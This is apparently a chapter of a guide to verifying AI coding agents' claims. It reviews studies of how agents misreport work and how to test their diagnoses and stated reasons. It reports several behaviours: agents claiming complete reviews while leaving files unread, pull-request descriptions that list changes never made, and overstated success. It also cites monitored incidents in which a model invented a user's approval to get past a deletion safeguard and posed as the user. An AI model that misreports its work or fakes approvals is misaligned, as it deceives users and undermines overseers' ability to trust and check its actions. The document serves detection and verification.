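Giving the work to more agents didn't solve the reporting problem. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, didn't disclose the gap. A main agent that delegates its reading has to rely on other agents' reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anyone checking such a report needs the subagents' tool calls as well as the main agent's.

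The rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers chose large collections with evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

### What it means when a report admits no gap

Someone who has only the final report will want to know how likely it is that the agent covered everything, given that it hasn't admitted leaving anything out. OverclaimBench's figures give an answer for its own tasks. Removing the 152 runs that disclosed a gap from the total of 1,140 leaves 988. Of those, 366 had touched every file:

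366 / 988 = 0.37

A report that admitted no gap therefore came from a complete review 37% of the time. Since 32% of all runs were complete, finding no admission in the report raises the probability of a complete review by just five percentage points. The benchmark gives all complete runs the same label whatever the agent wrote, so a few of the 366 complete runs may have included unnecessary reservations.

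The result was 47 out of 87 (54%) for Claude Fable 5 and 18 out of 92 (20%) for GPT-5.6-terra. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted two tasks and did not touch every file in either, so its figure was zero.

It would be a mistake to apply the 37% to every kind of work. Let c be the share of tasks that an agent completes, and m the share of incomplete tasks in which it admits no gap. The chance that a report without an admission comes from a completed task is then

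c / (c + (1 − c) × m)

With OverclaimBench's values, c = 0.321 and m = 0.804, this gives 0.37. If the tasks were easier and the agent completed 90% of them, with m unchanged, the result would be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.804), or about 0.92. The result is higher only because the agent leaves far fewer gaps. It is still just as unlikely to disclose one.

The 37% is therefore low largely because these agents so often left files out of these long reviews. It doesn't suggest that an agent asked to correct one spelling mistake has probably failed. The value of m might also be high for other long tasks, but five file reviews can't establish that. A team that wants a figure for its own work could estimate both numbers by checking a few dozen traces.

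A review that touches every file may still be shallow. Of the runs that did so, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Taken together, all the runs that touched every file missed about a third of the planted defects.

### Descriptions of pull requests

An agent that makes a code change usually also writes the pull request's description. Reviewers can compare that description with the diff even if they have no trace. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) did this automatically for 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a clear mismatch in 406 of them, or 1.7%.

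Their method gives each description a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether the change includes the types of files the description implies, such as test files if it mentions tests. The task-type part compares the wording with the task's label, such as "bug fix". An overall score below 0.61 counts as a clear mismatch. For example, a description that scored 1 for scope and task type but 0 for file types would be a clear mismatch, with an overall score of 0.6.

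Two of the researchers also judged 600 pull requests by hand. Against their judgements, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, so it missed nearly half of the misaligned descriptions. Those figures fit a sample with 42 misaligned descriptions, in which the score flagged 31 descriptions, 23 of them correctly.

It also can't show whether a particular sentence is true. If the shop's agent wrote "fixes the date comparison" but changed the right file in the wrong way, the description could still get a perfect score.

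Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or fully misaligned descriptions by hand into eight types. The most common, at 45.4%, was "phantom changes", in which the agent describes changes it did not make. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text. The other five types were all rarer.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The data can't establish that inaccurate descriptions made reviewers trust the agents less. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some of the mismatched pull requests were probably abandoned starts, and maintainers may have rejected them because there was nothing to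 merge.

People also write inaccurate descriptions, but Gong and colleagues didn't compare agents with people. Other studies have, by measuring how similar descriptions are to the code changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to their diffs than people's were, with average scores of 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure and 0.83 against 0.78 on another. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents scored higher than people on messages for individual steps (0.72 against 0.68) but slightly lower on descriptions of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88).

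The gaps between agents and people are small, and similarity is a poor test of truth. "The tests pass" and "the tests fail" contradict each other, yet they are about the same subject and share most of their words. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model as a detector, only 8% of its alarms were correct. These comparisons do not support the idea that agents describe their changes much worse than people do, but they do not show which group makes more false claims.

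### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What counts as a failure | Out of | How the researchers detected it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Denying or not mentioning unread files | 774 incomplete reviews | Program for coverage, model for wording | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim of any kind | 435 reports | People comparing claims with records | 37.24% |
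| Gong and colleagues | A description that clearly mismatches the change | 23,247 pull requests | Formula based on surface features | 1.7% |

The choice of denominator alone can change the reported rate substantially. OverclaimBench's 622 misleading runs are 80.4% of the incomplete reviews but 54.6% of all 1,140 runs. Yang and colleagues' figure is 37% by report and roughly 21% by claim, because a report fails if any one of its claims does.

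The definition of failure probably matters most in the comparison with pull requests. Yang and colleagues would count a description with five accurate sentences and one false one as unfaithful, but the formula would probably not flag it. Many false claims, such as those about test runs or deployment, also can't be detected from a diff.

Imperfect detection explains less of the gap. Correcting the 406 flagged pull requests for the detector's errors gives 406 × 0.742 / 0.548, or about 550, which is 2.4% of the total. This estimate is rough because the hand-checked sample deliberately covered the whole range of scores, so it wasn't representative of all pull requests. But the detector would have to be far worse than it appeared in that sample for the corrected rate to be near 37%.

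The studies also covered different agents. Gong and colleagues used a collection of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, while OverclaimBench tested models from 2026. No two of the studies measured the same thing, so the higher rates are not evidence that agents have become less honest.

The 37% figure from real coding sessions is probably the most relevant one for the shop's owner. If the task was a long review of many files, OverclaimBench is closer to the owner's situation.

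### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed tasks. This finding comes from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and the card's summary gives only the comparison, not a rate.

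A model that improves on earlier ones could still have a serious problem. In OverclaimBench, Claude Fable 5 gave a misleading account in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test Fable 5.1, and a result from Anthropic's audit can't be converted into a result on their benchmark.

They also note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. In their own tests, the three GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

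Anthropic also describes rare incidents from monitoring its internal use of the model, some of which involve a kind of false claim that the benchmarks don't cover. In one, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation giving permission that the user had never written. In another, the user had only told the model to post a review, but the model started a subagent, posed as the user, and claimed to have written the comments personally. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but in many of the monitored outputs the model had no restriction to get around.

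"You approved this" is a claim about what happened during the work, and it can be checked like the others. The check is against the user's own messages as the harness received them, not as the agent quotes them.

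## Testing the agent's diagnosis of a fault

A trace can show that an agent ran the tests, but not that it understood the bug. An agent's explanation of why a program fails is a claim about the program, and a useful one predicts what will happen if somebody changes something. The person with the failing program can test the explanation by making that change and checking the result.

### From a failure to a confirmed cause

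Programmers debug in roughly the same order whoever wrote the code. They reproduce the failure, reduce it to a simpler case, locate it, state a cause and change that cause. Then they check that the failure disappears when they remove the cause and returns when they restore it. Some agents get similar instructions. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids the agent from editing anything until it can name the cause and explain every step from there to the symptom. An agent may not follow its prompt, so its user still needs to know the steps.

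Before anyone knew why the shop's letters were going to old addresses, the agent might have given the diagnosis, "Some records have no date, so the function can't determine which is newer."

The owner starts by reproducing the failure. One customer registered in March 2025 and again in November, and her letters still go to the March address. When the owner runs the function on a copy of the original list, it returns the March record again. An agent can get this step wrong without anyone noticing, because it often runs the program in a separate environment, with stand-ins for the real database or mail server, where the failure may not occur. It may then write a script that fails in some other way and debug that. The owner should check that the script produces the symptom in the complaint. Agents may also give up before reproducing the failure. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues,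 2026), a study of bugs in systems that run across many machines, reports that some agents gave up on testing because they were trying to recreate a whole incident when a few small checks would have been enough.

Next the owner shrinks the failing input by deleting the other customers and then the fields that look irrelevant, keeping each cut only if the wrong record still survives. Two records remain, with one email address and the dates 2025-3 and 2025-11. Both have dates, so the missing dates that the agent blamed didn't cause this failure, though they may cause others. When nobody has read the program, people can't tell in advance which data is safe to remove, so they have to use trial and error. An agent can do this tedious work, and its result is easy to check by running the program on the reduced input.

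To locate a fault, programmers often search the program's history. Suppose the program worked 1,024 small changes ago. Testing the version in the middle shows which 512 changes include the one that broke it. The next test narrows those to 256, and after ten tests only one change is left, which somebody can read in a few minutes. This works if every version runs and the fault, once introduced, stays. But if an agent delivers 20,000 lines as a single change, there are no versions in between to test, so the search can show only that the fault is somewhere in those 20,000 lines.

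The trace may record the agent's separate edits, so someone could rebuild the versions in between, but many of those won't run because the agent was halfway through a change. It is easier to ask at the outset for small changes that each pass the tests. Failing that, the owner can do a binary search through the stages of a run instead of the versions of the code. If the data passes through 16 stages in sequence, checking it after the eighth shows whether the November address is already missing, and four such checks are enough to find the stage where it disappears.

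Knowing which line to look at doesn't explain why a program fails. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, illustrate this with a function that should return the middle of three numbers, x, y and z. A standard method looks for the line whose execution is most strongly associated with failure, and it picks line 6, which returns y. But a passing test also runs line 6. In that test x and y are equal, so returning y gives the right answer. The failing run goes wrong because y is smaller than x when the function reaches line 6. With the numbers 2, 1 and 3, for example, the function returns 1 instead of 2.

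Suppose the shop's agent offers a second diagnosis: the function compares dates as text, so it treats 2025-11 as older than 2025-3. The failure would also occur if the function simply kept whichever record came first. The owner needs a test for which the two explanations predict different results, such as swapping the records. March will survive again if the function compares dates as text, but November will survive if it keeps the first record. March survives, which rules out the second explanation. No test could rule out a diagnosis such as "there was a problem with date handling", because it doesn't predict any particular result.

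The owner then intervenes by writing the March date as 2025-03 and leaving the function alone. A text comparison now compares "0" with "1", so the function should keep the November entry, and it does. When the owner takes the zero out again, the failure returns. Agents tend to change several things at once when they repair a fault, which makes the cause harder to identify. If the agent rewrites the comparison, adds a rule for missing dates and restarts the printing program, and the letters then go to the right place, any of the three changes may have fixed the fault. The owner can ask for one change at a time, or undo the changes one by one to see which brings the failure back.

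Bringing the failure back guards against coincidence, which matters most when the failure is intermittent. If a program fails in one run out of five, three clean runs after a repair prove very little, because the unrepaired program would pass three in a row 51% of the time (0.8^3). That probability drops below 5% only at 14 clean runs in a row.

Finally, the owner can test the diagnosis on cases that weren't used to form it. If the function compares text, it should also get the pair 2025-9 and 2025-10 wrong, but get 2025-3 and 2025-7 right.

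### The tables that did not exist

A simple test can be enough to show that an agent's explanation is wrong. In a real case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, which parts of the program called indexers needed to read. It wrote, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only when challenged. It found that the routine discarded every chunk of SQL, the language used to give instructions to databases, because each chunk began with a comment.

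An invented chunk of this kind might look as follows:

```
-- Table of customers
CREATE TABLE customers (email TEXT, address TEXT);
```

The first line is a note for human readers, and the second creates the table. A routine that discards any chunk starting with two hyphens discards both lines.

The agent's explanation had three steps: the server calls the routine, the routine creates the tables, and the indexers find them. The agent had edited the code for the first step but only assumed the second. Before restarting the server, anyone could have tested the second step by running the routine by itself on an empty database and listing the tables. The tables named in the error messages should have been on the list, but it would have been empty.

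Some checks that look similar would have missed the fault. A test is informative only if its result would be different were the explanation wrong. Checking that the routine finished without an error would have been useless, since a routine that discards all its instructions runs nothing that could cause an error. Running it on a database that already had the tables would have been misleading, since the tables would be there even if the routine did nothing.

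The agent's second explanation, about the comments, also needed a test. Someone could delete the comment from one chunk and run the routine on an empty database, where one table should appear. They could then restore the comment and run the routine on another empty database, where that table should not appear. If no table appears in the first run, the routine has some other fault too.

Yang and colleagues classify this case as overstated success, one of 56 claims in which an agent took a real edit or a limited check as proof that something worked. The agent may well have been right that nothing was creating the tables, but it was wrong to claim that its change would create them.

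### Causes stated as facts

The same researchers put 12.4% of the claims they sorted into a separate category, faulty technical explanations. In 25 of these (7.4% of all the claims), the agent presented a cause as established when the evidence didn't establish it. In the other 17 (5.0%), it stated a false rule about how a tool or piece of code behaves.

One of the unsupported causes concerned an application that played no sound. The audio passed through several processing steps and then through a component that handed it to the player. A subagent suggested that this component might not be receiving any audio. The final report stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data", though nobody had tested it separately. The agent wrote a replacement that compiled, but that didn't show why the old version was silent. Later, sound played when the agent bypassed the whole chain of processing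 steps, but any step in the chain could still have been the cause.

In one case, a user asked an agent why a tool hadn't printed its usual closing message. The agent said the tool never prints the message in dry-run mode, where it shows what it would do without doing it. The user then produced the output of a dry run that included the message. This one counterexample refuted the agent's rule, but the missing message in the original run remained unexplained.

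The researchers sorted only errors that users had noticed, so the 12.4% doesn't measure how often agents' diagnoses are wrong, and it may well understate the problem. If an agent names the wrong cause but the workaround works, the user has little reason to complain.

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models attempt the same 100 programming tasks. They used other models to extract and check the claims each model made about the task and the existing code in its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before each action. Each attempt contained about 191 such claims, and at least 9.6% were false. The agents were wrong in 5.5% of their claims about what the task required and 13.5% of their claims about how the existing code behaved.

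Most of these errors were harmless, and 96.7% of successful attempts contained at least one. But the researchers traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches (proposed changes to the code) to false claims. They then replayed those attempts and corrected a claim just before the agent submitted its work. The agent fixed the defect linked to that claim in 89.0% of cases. Only 11.5% of the corrections made the whole task succeed, because other defects often remained or the tests did not recognise the correct behaviour.

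This is an intervention on the agent's beliefs, so it is better evidence than a correlation. It isn't conclusive, because an agent told that the code handles only two email fields might correct its patch whether or not the earlier mistake had caused the defect. The result is still encouraging for users, because supplying the right fact about the code usually gets the related defect fixed. But only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed attempts mattered, so finding the right one to correct is hard.

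### How well models locate faults in code

Jiang and colleagues measured diagnosis separately from repair. They collected 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems. An agent receives the bug report, any logs that came with it and the code from before the fix, and must name the blocks of code responsible. Three people independently marked the right blocks for each bug and then agreed on a final answer. Half of these blocks were no more than about four lines long, and nearly half of the bugs involved more than one block.

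OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, finding on average 86.1% of the right files, 72.6% of the right blocks and 58.2% of the right lines for each bug. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind, with 71.8% of the blocks. Both also named a good deal of code that wasn't at fault, and only 46% of the blocks Astra named were correct. An agent's diagnosis of a hard bug is therefore a decent guide to the right file but much less dependable for finding the right lines.

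The quality of the report made a large difference. Astra found 94.8% of the right blocks when the report named the exact faulty method (a unit of code) but had no record of where the program crashed. It found 65.6% when the report had neither the method's name nor a crash record, which is unfortunately when people most need help.

The researchers describe a habit they call tunnel vision, in which an agent settles on an early explanation and keeps adding detail to it. One bug report for ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, discussed how the servers vote at length. Agents searched only the folder with the voting code and produced a coherent but wrong diagnosis, because the fault was one folder up. Of 80 successful runs in which the order of reading was clear, only nine ended with a diagnosis in files other than the first two the agent opened. Easy bugs would produce the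 same pattern, so this doesn't prove that agents can't revise an early diagnosis, but it fits what the researchers saw in individual traces.

Repeating the question can expose an unstable diagnosis. Astra's results varied noticeably over three attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs. In another ZooKeeper case, the agent opened the same log in every run. In the runs that succeeded, it searched for the word "Exception", while in the runs that failed, it looked at particular lines or searched for entries about elections. If two runs give incompatible causes, at least one is wrong, and the owner can test the predictions that follow from each.

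Agreement between AI models is limited evidence that a diagnosis is right, because models can share a misunderstanding, especially if they all start from the same misleading report. Students in the focus groups of *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described getting stuck on bugs and turning to a different AI model, which got them no further because the models "kept giving similar answers".

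### How well models locate faults in running systems

When a website goes down, engineers first want to know which part of the system to look at. Many large sites consist of dozens or hundreds of small programs, called services, that send one another requests, and a failure in one often shows up as errors in another.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, assembled 90 such incidents from eight public collections. With its best models, OpenAI's general coding agent Codex named the faulty component first in about 87% of cases, compared with 5.5% for guessing. On three cheaper models, five agents that other researchers had designed specially for this job scored between 16% and 53%, while three simple set-ups that let the model reason in its own way scored between 65% and 77%.

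One incident suggests why. In an online shop, the inventory service had lost its connection to the programs that did its work, so requests to it were refused before reaching it. It therefore reported no errors, but the shopping-cart service, which depended on it, reported many. A specially designed agent followed a fixed procedure that never read the logs, and it wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. An agent that could choose its own queries searched the logs and found 1,291 lines in which the cart service reported refused connections to inventory. It then tested whether inventory was the cause by checking whether inventory's traffic had collapsed when the trouble began. Requests had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none.

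Bi and colleagues point out that one incident can't prove that fixed procedures cause the lower scores. The test was also easier than a full diagnosis, because an agent got full marks just for naming the right component. The answer "Inventory crashed" would have scored as well as the true explanation, but someone who acted on it might have spent the night restarting a healthy program.

A model can also reach the right diagnosis through an incomplete investigation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, asked eleven models to identify both the faulty component and the type of fault in 754 incidents staged in two demonstration systems. The best scores were 78% on one system and 68% on the other. The researchers had also mapped out the evidence needed to justify each answer. GPT-5, a model from 2025, gave the right diagnosis without collecting all of that evidence in 33.1% of cases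 on the first system and 29.4% on the second.

An agent can also reach a correct repair by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study called AgentLens, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed the tests had reached a correct patch by a chaotic or unverified route, depending on the model. A lucky diagnosis still helps with that repair, but its explanation reads just like one the agent worked out. The user can tell them apart only by checking the trace for evidence or testing what the diagnosis predicts.

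Stronger models give more consistent results, but they may still make some of the same mistakes. In Bi and colleagues' tests, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna solved about a third of the incidents in some attempts but not in others. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell to 7–8%. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study of five models in which the most common diagnostic mistakes persisted in the more capable models, and better prompts alone did not eliminate them.

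### What a diagnosis does for the repair

Smytzek and colleagues tried giving agents a better diagnosis than they would have found themselves. Their program, which uses no language model, runs the failing tests and then passing tests that use some of the same code. It records details such as which conditions held and how values compared, then adds to the bug report an ordered list of the points where the failing runs differ from the passing ones. With the list, five repair agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 resolved 70.9% of 300 real issues, up from 48.5% without it. With Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, the rate rose from 31.2% to 56.1%.

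The researchers also ran controls. A list taken from a different bug made almost no difference, so the agents weren't just benefiting from a longer prompt. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the list or cut it down to locations alone, so the agents benefited mainly from an ordered account of how the failure came about.

However, the program needs tests that reproduce the failure. The researchers took theirs from the benchmark, but a user with only a customer's complaint would first have to write some. Access to the tests can't fully explain the gains, because the agent that gained most already ran them. The list also doesn't prove a cause, since a difference between failing and passing runs may be a consequence of the fault. The researchers say that only an experiment that alters the program's state could settle the cause.

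A bad diagnosis may be worse than none. In a trial on six bugs, Jiang and colleagues gave a repair agent a diagnosis that covered the faulty code well, one that covered it poorly, or none. The agent edited the right block in 50.0% of attempts with the good diagnosis, 11.1% with no diagnosis and 0% with the poor one. Six bugs are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the result makes sense, because an agent that relies on a wrong diagnosis will tend to edit the wrong code.

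An agent can turn its explanation into a test that a computer can run. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) does this by generating inputs that should trigger the bug and checking whether a proposed patch handles them. This is a good way to make a vague diagnosis specific, but the test can only check what the explanation includes. The tests accepted 140 incorrect patches. In 51 cases, the original report described the wrong behaviour without saying what should happen instead, so the test had no correct behaviour to check for. In another 15 cases, it rejected a correct patch because the agent had written the test wrongly.

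### Whether explanations help people spot an error

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that comes close to testing whether people catch a bad explanation when they see the code next to it. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong. Some assertions came with an English comment explaining them, and the comments also varied in quality.

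Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. Professional experience and familiarity with AI tools made no detectable difference.

The worst example involved a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The faulty assertion kept the repeated 1 from the first list, so it compared [1] with [1, 1] and rejected the correct result. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion identified it as wrong, though trying it on one list with a repeated number would have revealed the error.

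The comments did not help overall, even when they were accurate. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants judged less accurately than with an exact comment, and they felt more confident than participants who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). The incomplete explanations seem to have made people feel they had understood.

The researchers then watched ten more programmers think aloud. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a concrete counterexample. They were mistaken in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied partly on intuition. The sample is small, but it is some evidence for trying an input rather than rereading the explanation.

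The participants were judging assertions about code that they could take to be correct, so the experiment doesn't show how often a persuasive diagnosis leads someone to accept a faulty repair. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports an online experiment with 34 participants, some of whom gave agreement with the AI as a reason for their decision, but only when they had seen an explanation. This suggests that people give some weight to the explanation itself. The experiment included no flawed recommendations, however, so it can't show whether they were wrong to do so. Answering that would take a trial that combines good and bad repairs with good, bad and missing explanations.

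### When the artefact is a trained network

The same steps apply to a trained network, although nobody can read its weights the way they can read code. Suppose an agent has built a spam filter for the shop, and the filter keeps marking a supplier's genuine invoices as spam.

The owner can reproduce the failure by giving the filter one of these emails, then delete words from the email while the filter still marks it as spam. The shortest version might be "Invoice attached", and a test with "Agenda attached" might get through. The owner then has a failing run and a passing run that differ by one word.

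The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between the input and the verdict. In activation patching, a researcher records the activations in both runs, copies one from the passing run into the failing run, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the filter now lets the email through, and catches it again when the researcher restores the old value, then the verdict depended on that activation for this pair of emails.

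A negative result is much weaker evidence. Suppose the filter catches any email that scores above 1, and two activations each add 2 to the score when the word "invoice" appears, so the email scores 4. Replacing either activation with its value of 0 from the passing run lowers the score to 2, and the filter still catches the email. Replacing both lowers it to 0, and the filter lets the email through. A researcher who tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Redundancy also makes the halving method unreliable, because that method works only if the difference is in one place.

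Even a positive result doesn't show that the activation responds only to invoices. It might respond to anything about money, and the researcher would have to test many more emails to find out. Copying a value can also put the network into a combination of activations that no real email would produce, in which case the researcher may learn little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

Patching also can't show where the fault came from. Suppose the agent says that the filter marks genuine invoices as spam because nearly all the invoices in its training data were spam. To test this, the owner has to change the data by adding genuine invoices, then retrain the filter and try it on new emails. But training usually starts from random weights, so a second filter may treat invoices differently even if it learns from the same data. The owner should therefore train several filters on the old data and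 several on the new. If the first group keeps marking genuine invoices as spam and the second doesn't, the results support the agent's explanation. This might take an afternoon for a small filter. A single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so explanations that attribute its faults to training data are much harder to test this way.

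## Judging the reasons an agent gives for its choices

The shop's owner can test a diagnosis by running the program, but running it can't show whether the agent really chose a hash table "for speed". Finding out requires testing how the model behaves under different conditions or examining the computation inside it. Researchers have tried both, mostly on questions with very short answers.

### What a model can base its answer on

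If the owner asks, "Why did you do it this way?", the model can draw on its weights and its context. The training data that shaped its weights included a great deal of what programmers have written about hash tables. Its context is the text that the harness passes to it. In the session that produced the function, the context may include the owner's request, the files the agent read and any working text the agent wrote. In a new session, it may include only the finished function.

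Sometimes the context contains useful evidence. If the working text includes the line "the supplier module uses a hash table, so I'll do the same", the agent can quote it and the owner can look it up. That line is better evidence than a reason composed afterwards, although working text can also leave out influences.

Without such a line, the answer may be only a reconstruction. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other output, with no information about how it reached its earlier answer. If so, another model, or a programmer who had never heard of the shop, could look at the same function and say "for speed" just as well. They add that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision, because models' accuracy shifts when people ask them to explain.

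The opposing view is that a model has some privileged access to itself, meaning information about its own decisions that nobody could get by watching only its inputs and outputs. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. In principle, a model could therefore draw on its earlier decision, or simulate it, when it explains. Within one session it can also reuse some of the intermediate numbers it computed for earlier text. So the claim that a model has no privileged access seems too strong, but a model might not use this information when somebody asks for a reason.

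These views lead to different predictions. If a model only reconstructs its reasons after the fact, an outsider's explanation of the model's choice should be just as informative as the model's own.

### The sum that a model explained wrongly

In one well-known case, researchers could compare a model's explanation with at least part of its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The researchers traced how the model's internal features influenced one another and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other calculated its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The two results combined to give 95.

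When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a valid way to add 36 and 59, so checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that the model had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

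The shop's agent may have learned to say "for speed" in the same way.

One addition problem isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Anthropic also found a case where the model's written reasoning matched its computation. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning described a calculation that the researchers found no sign of.

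The tracing method also has serious limits. Even on short prompts, it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. A person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. A coding session can run to many thousands of words, so nobody could routinely trace the choice of a hash table this way.

### Changing the input and asking again

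In most tests, researchers therefore change the model's input rather than its internals, and check whether its answer changes in the way its explanation implies.

Madsen and colleagues give the example of a model that rejects a candidate for a senior programming job. The researchers ask it to make a small edit to the CV that would change its answer to yes. The model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. They then give it the edited CV in a new session. If it now says yes, the explanation passes a self-consistency check. They use a new session because the model might otherwise say yes only because they had asked for a CV that would get that answer.

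They ran this check and two others on versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. In the other two, the model had to identify or blank out the words that its answer depended on. The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, edits worked best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and blanking out for the larger Falcon model. The researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

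The method's weaknesses still matter, although those models are long out of date. A model could pass without any information about itself. Most people would guess that a computer science degree helps with a programming job, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model would pass just by imitating people well enough, both when it decides and when it edits. The check also needs an explanation that names something definite to change, so they could not apply it to ordinary free-form reasons. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make a broader objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that tests like these show whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings.

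Other researchers change the input and then read the explanation. They might add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its explanation never mentions the professor, the explanation has left out what changed the answer. This test exposed many unfaithful explanations in older models. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) observes that the test stops working as models improve, because they no longer follow the hints. It reports that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that ignores the hints may still explain its ordinary decisions badly.

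Edits can also mislead the person running the test. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) note in *NeuroFaith* that a model may base its new answer on some other part of the edited text. An edit may also test the wrong thing. Mayne and colleagues cite a case in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer can't predict the model's answer from this explanation without knowing how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

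### Supplying the fact that was missing

Design decisions often involve rejecting an alternative. The shop's agent might say that it wrote its own date code because the existing library can't read months without a leading zero. This reason includes a factual claim about the library, and someone could test the reason by removing the supposed defect and seeing whether the agent then uses the library.

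Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models' stated reasons using questions about films and people. Each model chose between candidates with short profiles, then identified which one it had ruled out and what that profile lacked. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a 1921 film "because the profile does not mention the director's death". Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model then chose that film and cited the new sentence. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original choice and gave the same reason as before.

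Across 387 such cases with three small open-weight models, the named fact affected the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two had an effect, it was the named fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (p = 0.021 after correction for multiple tests). This suggests that some of the stated reasons did influence the choice. But the difference wasn't significant with three other models, or when the original three chose among six candidates.

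The clearest result is that an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when he added it to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. This is a problem for any test that relies on edits. Someone who adds a missing fact and sees the decision change might credit the fact, when part of the effect came from adding any text there.

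Some reasons can be shown to be false without a second run. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact that the model said was missing. The shop's owner can do a similar check by giving the date library a month without a leading zero. If the library reads it correctly, the agent's reason for rejecting it was false as a description of the library, whatever role that reason played in the decision.

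This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model is likely to have. Rastogi is unusually open about how fragile such measurements are. He reports that a mistake in his software for reading the models' choices would have raised the number of significant results from four to six.

### Comparing the reason with the model's activations

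Bhan and colleagues developed NeuroFaith to test a model's explanations against its internal activations as well as its answers. They asked questions that normally take two steps to answer, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. The usual steps are to identify the director as Ingmar Bergman, then his country as Sweden.

1. Another model reads the explanation and picks out the linking name, here Bergman.
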